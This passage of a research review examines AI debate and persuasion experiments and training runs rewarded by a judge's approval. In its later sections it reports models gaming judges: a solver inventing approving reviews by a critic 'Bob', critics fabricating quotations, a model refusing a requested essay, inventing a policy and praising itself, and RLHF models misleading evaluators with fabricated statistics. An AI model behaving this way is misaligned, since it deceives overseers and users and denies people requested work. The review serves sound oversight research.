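One debate shows how an opponent can expose a misleading reply to an obvious objection. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and held back an existing market. The debater for the false statement wrote in its opening, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This addressed the ban before the other debater could discuss it, and it would have been a good reply if no such aircraft had existed. But the other opening statement described Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. A single adviser could have used the same line, and a judge who had never heard of Concorde would have had no obvious question to ask.

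The advisers were instructed to combine reasoning with "persuasive rhetoric" and to answer the judge's questions. The instructions did not mention anticipating objections, and Carro and colleagues did not report how often the advisers did so. Judges may have accepted false statements because the adviser seemed to have dealt with the other side, because they lacked a fact that an opponent would have supplied, or because a fluent and confident answer was enough. Preemptive rebuttal may have caused consultancy's poor results, but the results would look much the same if the advisers had never answered an objection in advance.

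Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helped people judge claims it didn't cover. Another 89 people read a debate on one aspect of a subject and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58% of the time, about as often as people asked about the debated claim, but 58% was not clearly better than guessing. An opponent's correction may help people judge related false claims, but the evidence is weak.

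### Panels of human judges

An adviser's rebuttal might satisfy one judge but leave another with an unanswered question, which is a reason to use several judges. Carro and colleagues tried three ways of combining judges' opinions.

Some people read a debate and then discussed it in an online chat with a few other participants. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate. It was 62% after the discussion, but their confidence had risen from 66 to 71. Other people discussed the debate with two AI models. Their accuracy rose from 50% to 54% after the debate and to 57% after the discussion, though chance could explain both changes.

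Voting without discussion did better. After collecting individual answers, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had separately read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The result still needs to be tested with panels assembled in advance.

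Voting improves accuracy only under certain conditions. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At 61%, roughly the accuracy of one person after a debate in these experiments, the majority would be right about 66% of the time. At 48.75%, the accuracy after consultancy, the majority would be right about 48% of the time, so voting would reduce accuracy very slightly.

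Judges who read the same argument are also unlikely to make independent mistakes. If an adviser answers an easy objection so well that people don't look for others, all three judges may stop there. Carro and colleagues found a related limit even after debates. When most members of a group began with a mistaken view of the general subject, the confidence-weighted vote was right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% when most began with an accurate one.

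All of these panels read debates, so their results do not show how well a panel would judge a single adviser. Several judges might do better if they questioned the adviser separately than if they voted on one shared conversation, because each could ask about a different gap. The judge who uncovered the missing words about the changelings did this kind of questioning alone, but needed nine rounds, and the adviser had to quote from a text that the software could check.

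## Measurements of persuasion by AI systems

Experiments on the persuasiveness of AI systems have been much larger than experiments on judges, some with tens of thousands of participants. Most are about political opinions, so their results show how far a system can move people more clearly than whether it moves them towards the truth.

### How a persuasion evaluation works

Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to an AI system that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group gives both ratings without a persuasive conversation, which shows how much answers change just because people have thought about the question twice. If both groups start at an average of 40 out of 100, and the group that talked to the AI ends at 52 and the control group at 42, the conversation moved opinion by 10 points.

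In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

A large shift in people's ratings after a conversation may be a shift towards the truth, so it does not by itself show that anyone was misled. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Both can produce the same change in ratings.

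Some researchers therefore score accuracy separately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used one AI model to pick out every checkable claim in the study's conversations and a second to search the web and rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, these ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

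This method checks the supporting claims but not the conclusion. In the Great Wall example, the remark about the telephone wire would score well because it is true.

Researchers also learn little from before-and-after ratings about what happened during the conversation. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) points out that researchers usually write a short prompt and leave the content to the model, so every conversation is different. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts, not just the prompt, to find out whether the model raised objections to its own case.

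### Which instructions made models persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In each one, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The table compares seven of these with the basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

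| Prompt | What the model had to do | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | 2.29 points higher |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a compelling story | At most 1.37 points higher |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | At most 1.37 points higher |
| Debate | Combine techniques found in British parliamentary debates | At most 1.37 points higher |
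| Mega | Use any or none of the other strategies | At most 1.37 points higher |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's core values | Lower |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | Lower |

The information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Prompts that produced more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

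None of the prompts mainly instructed the model to answer objections. The debate prompt may have encouraged some rebuttal, but mixed it with other techniques. Deep canvassing gave the model a chance to learn the listener's objections before it argued, yet it worked worse than the basic prompt. This may be because a model that uses its turns to ask questions has fewer left for presenting facts.

Some conversations in the experiments came closer to preemptive rebuttal. The model saw the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it beforehand, so it could have answered objections before the participant raised them. Across all the ways Hackenburg and colleagues gave models personal information, the average gain was only 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one point.

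The gain would probably be larger if answering a listener's own objections in advance were very persuasive. But the models were not instructed to use the information this way, and participants could raise the same objections themselves during the conversation. The gain would also exclude any benefit models already got from answering objections common to most listeners.

Conversation had a larger effect. GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than with a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive. In conversation, a model can answer objections as people raise them, but the comparison doesn't isolate how much this helped, because the conversations also contained more words and facts.

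### More persuasive and less accurate

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims scored above 50 for accuracy. However, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. The figure for GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

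Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had other models write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. For the open models in the second experiment, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

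The 500 or so conversations expected to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points on average. The models made about 22 claims in each, and nearly 30% were inaccurate. In an average conversation, they made between five and six claims, and 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives roughly six or seven inaccurate claims in each of the 500 conversations and one in an average conversation.

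Yet inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones.

This is only partly reassuring for someone judging an AI adviser. The adviser may gain nothing by lying, but the judge may give an inaccurate claim as much weight as an accurate one.

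### AI systems against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of fundraising conversations. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether their partner was human, and the control group chatted about a neutral topic.

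| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The AI systems wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems persuaded people no more than the coached debaters did. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

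Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have contributed too. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

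Hackenburg and colleagues also considered whether the AI systems persuaded people by sounding certain. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had earlier linked an AI system's advantage over paid human persuaders to its use of emphatic words such as "completely". In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems used fewer such words than people did, and controlling for this difference did not reduce the systems' advantage.

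Shortening the replies probably removed rebuttals as well as facts, so the length limit doesn't isolate the effect of facts. A 294-word reply has room to make a case, raise two objections and answer both, while a 54-word reply may barely have room for the case. Slowing the replies down gave people more time to think of objections.

Among people who took part again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect a judge who has to approve or reject an answer right after reading the argument.

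### Open and covert persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for their own purposes over eight weeks. For some voters, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

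The researchers measured the share of people who would support a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved this share by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

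In the covert condition, the chatbot mentioned universal basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was meant to persuade, and 40% of those people never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who received a covert argument, the effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The sentences that named the policy totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

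The open conversation is the better comparison for someone judging an AI adviser, because the judge has asked for an argument and is reading it closely. Participants rated the chatbot in that conversation as far more biased, and far more likely to be trying to persuade them, than a chatbot that talked about autumn. They still changed their minds, so a judge may be easy to persuade even when they know that an adviser is arguing for one side.

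Velez and colleagues also noticed that the covert chatbot often acknowledged basic income's supposed benefits before expressing doubts when it opposed the policy, but often argued directly, without mentioning drawbacks, when it supported it. The more direct, supportive arguments had a larger effect (0.057 standard deviations) than the opposing ones (0.022).

This is weak evidence against acknowledging the other side. The chatbot raised arguments for the policy more often than arguments against it, and the two sets went to people who had started with opposite opinions. The researchers also did not randomly assign the acknowledgements, and acknowledging a benefit is different from answering an objection.

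### Persuading people of true and false claims

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue either for or against conspiracy theories, which is close to comparing true claims with false ones. The 3,996 American participants were uncertain about the theories they discussed, as a judge might be about an answer. The instructions allowed the models to lie.

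Models could substantially raise or lower participants' belief in conspiracy theories, and those arguing against a theory were not consistently more persuasive than those arguing for it. Participants rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards. But large changes of belief were more common when a model argued against a theory, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for the theories.

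Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that made-up information did not help. A likely explanation is that plenty of true facts usually support each side of a political issue, while few support a false conspiracy theory. An adviser defending a false answer also has few true facts to use, so checking its facts should limit it more than it would limit a political campaigner. Costello and colleagues did not test whether such an adviser could get around this by choosing an easy objection and answering it accurately.

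### A fact-checker that was sometimes wrong

Han, Ma and colleagues, in *Beyond Detection*, studied ED2D, a system that checks claims by staging a debate between two teams of AI agents. One team argues that the claim is true and the other that it is false. The teams rebut each other and look up evidence on Wikipedia, and then AI judges give a verdict. The verdict was correct for 78% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated.

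The researchers then showed people claims with no explanation, with ED2D's debate and verdict, with the article from Snopes, or with both. Half the participants saw claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and half saw claims it had misclassified. All knew that explanations might come from an unreliable AI system, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly.

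| | No explanation | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False claims, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True claims, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |
| False claims, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |

When ED2D called a claim true, people accepted it more often, by about 14 points if the claim was true and about 18 points if it was false. They followed the system about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Also reading the Snopes article helped, but people who saw both explanations still did worse than those who read only Snopes.

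If these effects held for all 448 claims, showing people ED2D's explanations would still raise their accuracy by about eight points. As in open consultancy, they would gain because the system is usually right.

This result is relevant to preemptive rebuttal because readers received a finished case in which one system had written both the objections and the replies. It suggests that including an opposing side in the text does not ensure that readers notice a wrong conclusion. But Han and colleagues did not test a version without the rebuttals, and people may have relied on the verdict and largely ignored the debate. Each condition had only 25 participants.

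### Forceful arguments before a model judge

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, gave a model judge two answers to each question. One model explained the true answer neutrally. Another was instructed to defend a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without expressing doubt or mentioning opposing evidence. The judge picked an answer and stated its confidence. Neither model could reply to the other.

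One measure was how often the judge chose the false answer. A second measure gave more weight to confident mistakes. It was the judge's total confidence on the questions where it was fooled, divided by its total confidence on all questions. Suppose a judge is fooled on two questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 each time, and is right on the other eight with a confidence of 0.5 each time. It is fooled 20% of the time, but the weighted measure is 1.8 divided by 5.8, or 31%.

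Even small models could write false arguments that fooled the judge, often when the judge was confident in its answer. For most of the five models tested, the weighted measure was lowest when answers were limited to between 90 and 120 words. Very short answers may leave out facts the judge needs, and long ones give a persuader more room to argue.

The ban on opposing evidence also ruled out preemptive rebuttal, so the experiment shows that a one-sided case can fool a model judge without it. Agarwal and Khanna did not let the model with the true answer argue persuasively, so their results cannot show whether a persuasive style helps false claims more than true ones. They also used the same kind of model as speaker and judge, and human judges may respond differently.

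### Separating facts from answered objections

Researchers can study preemptive rebuttal by labeling arguments that people have already heard. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), five professional annotators read 51 debates between people and AI models or between two models, and labeled, among other things, whether each argument addressed the counterarguments. They agreed closely on their labels for the arguments, which suggests that people can reliably label whether an argument answers objections.

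De Wynter and Yuan tested whether AI models would give the same labels as people, and found that they often did not. The researchers did not use their label for answering objections to estimate whether doing so changed more minds. That label also covers replies to objections the other side had already made, so it would overcount preemptive rebuttal.

None of the experiments described here separates the effect of answering objections from the effect of supplying many facts. A model that makes 37 checkable claims in a conversation may use some to support its case and others to answer objections, but a count of claims does not distinguish between them.

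One result suggests that AI models do not always need many facts to persuade people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI models reduced belief in conspiracy theories about very recent events, when little evidence against the theories was available. The models must have relied partly on something else, perhaps on answering the reasons people gave for their beliefs. People who had heard the arguments against conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump were also less receptive to such theories about the second. This resembles the protection against new objections found in some inoculation experiments.

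The objections listeners raise may affect persuasion as much as those the speaker raises. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. Many of them saw little point in trying to persuade something that could not really hold an opinion.

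If judges behave the same way, they will raise fewer objections to an AI adviser, and more of the objections they consider will be ones the adviser chose. However, de Wynter and Yuan found the opposite among people who listened to recorded debates. Listeners who did not know an AI was involved changed their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew. Each group had only five listeners. None of them could argue back, so Tomaino's explanation would not apply to them.

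Labelling the rebuttals in existing conversations would be cheaper than running a new experiment that keeps the evidence equal, but it would show only whether rebuttals are correlated with persuasion. Outside researchers can read only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 comparison with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld the rest because many contain personal information and someone could use transcripts marked with their results to train more persuasive models.

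## Training runs that reward convincing a judge

Because training on feedback rewards approval, a developer can make a model more persuasive without meaning to.

### Two ways to win approval

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 60% of all answers. The model could raise this to 64% by getting 60% of the questions right. It could earn the same reward without being right more often, by making its wrong answers convincing enough for the judge to accept 48% of them.

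The judge's average approval is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*, where *a* is the share of answers that are right, *r* is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Training on approval rewards an increase in any of the three, including any increase in *w* that preemptive rebuttals cause.

Skill at persuasion may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them. Kenton and colleagues repeated their 2026 training runs with only a fifth of the mathematics problems. The model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems, while the model rewarded for a judge's approval lost less of its ability to win approval. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge makes the same mistakes on many problems, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.

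### Training that misled human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with human judges. They trained models on automatic stand-ins for human approval, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues first taught it to imitate arguments people wrote in Michael and colleagues' debate experiments. They then trained it with one of two automatic raters. One imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website.

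In the programming task, another model wrote programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, out of an average of 34.

In the main study, 35 experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, too little time to read the whole passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The judges did not know which version of a model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

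Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rater based on verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, rater based on chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

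The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the training must have changed how convincing the mistakes were. With the first rater, people were wrong in 58.5% of their verdicts, which is worse than random guessing. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers, even though Wen and colleagues had dropped people who agreed too readily with the model in a practice round.

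A control run suggested that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, correctness improved and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose far less. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the model was not rewarded for improving them, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### What the evaluators found convincing

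Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had persuaded them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing. The trained version also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. It argued more consistently than the untrained version, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, revealing that its argument was unreliable.

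One of the published examples contains a preemptive rebuttal. The question concerned the effect of redirecting funds involving open-access journals, which are free to read. The right answer was that the publications could improve overall, but the model argued that publishers would have more money. The untrained version gave a loose chain of reasons, while the trained version presented a quotation in which publishers object that nobody can pay for open access, then answered the objection with estimates of the billions that open access would add to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the model's answer and wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

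Even if the figures were accurate, a gain to the whole economy would not show that publishers' funds would grow. The rebuttal dealt with an objection that had little to do with the question. But the evaluator commented on the statistics and not the objection, and Wen and colleagues did not count how often either version answered objections in advance. So it is unclear whether training made such rebuttals more common or more persuasive.

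The programs are a closer parallel to answering only the easy objections. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Like a judge with a weak opponent, the evaluators had independent checks, since they chose the tests themselves, but the tests were too easy to separate right programs from wrong ones. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

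People with more time might have caught more of these errors, and both models were small by current standards. The reading model may also have had unusually little chance to improve its accuracy. The published list of its training inputs includes the question and the two options but not the passage, and without the passage, a model has few ways to earn more reward except by arguing better. Still, the control run shows that some improvement in accuracy was possible.

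### A solver that wrote its own reviews

The judges in the remaining training experiments were AI models, so the results can suggest risks for human judges but not measure them. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the judge was a small Gemini model that stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The solver, a larger model, started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

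Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth, and its written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The solver learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also learned to write comments in the voices of the judge and of a critic called Bob, although these runs had no critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60% almost all of them did.

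The name came from the prompt, which told the solver that an opponent called Bob would scrutinise its reasoning for any error and that its solution had to withstand his criticism. A solver could meet this demand honestly by checking for gaps and dealing with them. After training, the solver instead reported that Bob had looked for errors and found none. Kenton and colleagues do not describe a run without Bob in the prompt, so it is unclear whether a solver would have invented a critic on its own.

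### The nine letters

One published answer, from the later part of a run without a critic, shows what such a report can hide. It responds to the following problem. A boss gives a secretary nine letters to type during the day, numbered in the order of delivery. Each new letter goes on top of the pile, and the secretary always types the top one next. At lunchtime the secretary tells a colleague only that letter 8 is done. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

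The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 was either still in the pile or already typed, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. It assumed that letter 9 arrived on top of whatever was left, so the secretary would type it first and work down the pile. Each combination then produces exactly one order, so the solver answered 128.

It followed this argument with a review by "Bob", who agrees with each step in turn and ends with "Bob can't find flaws". A "Judge" then explains why the reasoning is right, and further comments call the problem an "easy win". The real judge accepted the answer.

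But 128 is wrong, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch. It might also arrive in the middle of the afternoon, after the secretary has typed some of the older letters. If letters 2 and 5 are left over, for example, there are four possible orders:

- 5, 2 (the secretary typed letter 9 before lunch)
- 9, 5, 2
- 5, 9, 2
- 5, 2, 9

The solver counted only the second of these. In general, if *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places among them or be absent, which makes *k* + 2 orders. There are C(7, *k*) ways to choose which *k* letters remain. The correct count adds up C(7, *k*)(*k* + 2) for every *k* from 0 to 7:

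7 × 2⁶ + 2 × 2⁷ = 448 + 256 = 704

To expose the error, a real critic would only have had to ask when letter 9 arrived or whether the secretary typed it before lunch. In the invented review, "Bob" considers the possibility that no letters are left and calls it fine. That can happen only if the secretary typed letter 9 in the morning, but in the solver's account letter 9 is always left. The real judge also failed to notice that its own explanation has the secretary typing letter 9 last, although the solver had put it first. Both orders are possible, which is one reason that 128 is too low.

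The solver claims that a hostile reader, "Bob", searched for objections and found none. Because Bob never states an objection, this is not strictly preemptive rebuttal. The solver could write the same review for any answer, right or wrong, so the review should not raise a judge's confidence.

It is harder to say whether the review influenced this judge. The judge's explanation repeats the solver's steps without mentioning Bob. Kenton and colleagues observed that such comments appeared alongside high rewards for wrong answers, but they did not report deleting the comments to see whether the verdicts changed. A habit can also spread in training because it appears alongside something else that earns approval, such as the confident shortcut in this answer.

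### What a trained critic changed

In the debate runs, the same model learned to play both solver and critic, so the solver faced real criticism. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lasted much longer, and the solver did not start impersonating the judge or the critic. The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on new problems.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
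|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the correct answers. The advantage of two percentage points is small and is based on only four runs with a critic and three without. More importantly, accuracy fell after its peak in the runs without a critic but stayed near its peak in the runs with one. Developers who have no answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they would not know when to stop training.

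Other remedies did not work. The judge was easier to fool when it compared two solutions than when it read one, and asking the solver to number its steps lowered its accuracy. In preliminary runs, a ready-made critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. A critic may therefore need to keep learning as the solver's arguments change.

Published debates show the critic making both valid and invalid objections. In one, the solver had to minimise an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach the lowest value the solver's method allowed. The critic explained in a few sentences that an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one at this value. The judge correctly ruled against the solver. In another, the solution was right, but the critic accused the solver of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked the algebra and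 rejected the accusation.

### Critics that hacked the judge

The critic also earned its reward by convincing the judge, so it had the same reason as the solver to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding reduced its reward. Critics instructed only to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. They exposed real gaps, but they also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem.

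When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticism. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to their less technical account of the work. They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward for exceeding the limit. Accuracy held up under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

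The good result is therefore evidence for debate with short critiques. Kenton and colleagues expect that training on debate will usually lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. However, a 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

Critics became less honest when the judge was weaker. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Critics then made up quotations from the solutions, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the judge. Giving the solver a turn to reply improved the judge's verdicts and brought accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. The extra turn made no difference with the stronger judge. The solver's replies also became emphatic, with capital letters and accusations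 against the critic, but they at least answered the critic's objections rather than ones the solver had chosen.

A second research team ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems and saw more serious judge hacking. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to attack sound solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and condemn it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. An opponent's objections can evidently mislead a judge as badly as the objections a speaker raises itself.

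It can also be hard to convince a judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the correct answers as the reward, and it learned reasonably well. They rewarded another critic only if the judge reached the right verdict after reading its comments, and that critic improved slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too attached to its first opinion.

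After training, Kenton and colleagues keep the solver and discard the critic. They accept that the critic may lie if its attacks make the solver more accurate. This reasonably defends the method for training, but it does not help a person who must read the debate and decide whom to believe.

### A refusal that praised itself

Unlike mathematics problems, most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general requests and used one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They taught smaller models to imitate its scores, then used these models as judges in training. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

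The judges that scored immediately were easy to fool. Models trained with them earned almost perfect rewards, but the strong model's scores for their answers eventually fell. For models trained with judges that reasoned first, the strong model's scores rose too. This seemed to show real improvement, but Liu and colleagues read the most successful model's answers and found that it had learned to fool both its training judge and the strong model.

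One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response and added a note that it had "correctly refused the task, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives". Below the note, it made up a policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of its answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

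Parts of this come closer to preemptive rebuttal than the invented review of the letters problem does. The obvious objection is that the user asked for an essay and didn't get one, and the made-up policy rebuts that objection before the judge can raise it. The note is self-praise presented as someone else's writing.

The same tactics worked on a judge that was not used in training. On a public test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the small model's output to an established competitor's about 90% of the time, which put the model ahead of several leading systems. Liu and colleagues rewrote the strong judge's instructions several times to warn it about this pattern, but it still gave the answers high scores. Models trained from two other starting points did worse on the public test.

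These findings apply only to model judges, because a person who had asked for an essay would see that there wasn't one. People could still be harmed indirectly if they chose a system based on a model judge's scores.

### Mistakes that convince without a rebuttal

Training can make mistakes more convincing even without invented reviews. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The instructions prevented the model from reasoning at length, so it solved only about a fifth of the problems. After two rounds of training, its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

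In the formula for approval, *a* and *r* hardly changed and *w* rose. Other models also accepted more of the wrong answers, although they had not taken part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen) | 65% | 91% |
| A larger model from the same family | 57% | 77% |
| Llama | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

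Requiring three different models to agree therefore gave only limited protection. Zhou argues that judges shown an answer tend to assess how plausible it looks, so they share many blind spots. This is another reason to doubt panels whose members all read the same argument, although Zhou did not test human panels.

Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, 1 − *a*, so the gap is small when a model is usually right. When Zhou let the models reason at length, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

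The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly set out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They are unlikely to have won approval by answering more objections, so a rise in wrong approvals after training does not by itself show that preemptive rebuttal was responsible. The same caution applies to wrong approvals by the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study.

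### Answering before judging

Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer and reject the one it was given when in doubt still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the other answer the whole time. The judge could solve these problems, but seeing someone else's answer had apparently kept it from relying on its own work.

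An even stricter version hid the solver's answer until the judge had finished. When Zhou trained a model with rewards from this judge, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the method prevented the inflated approval but did not make the model better at mathematics.

A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of wrong approvals can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems. The judge in this experiment solved 93% of the problems, so its rate of wrong approvals could be at most 7%.

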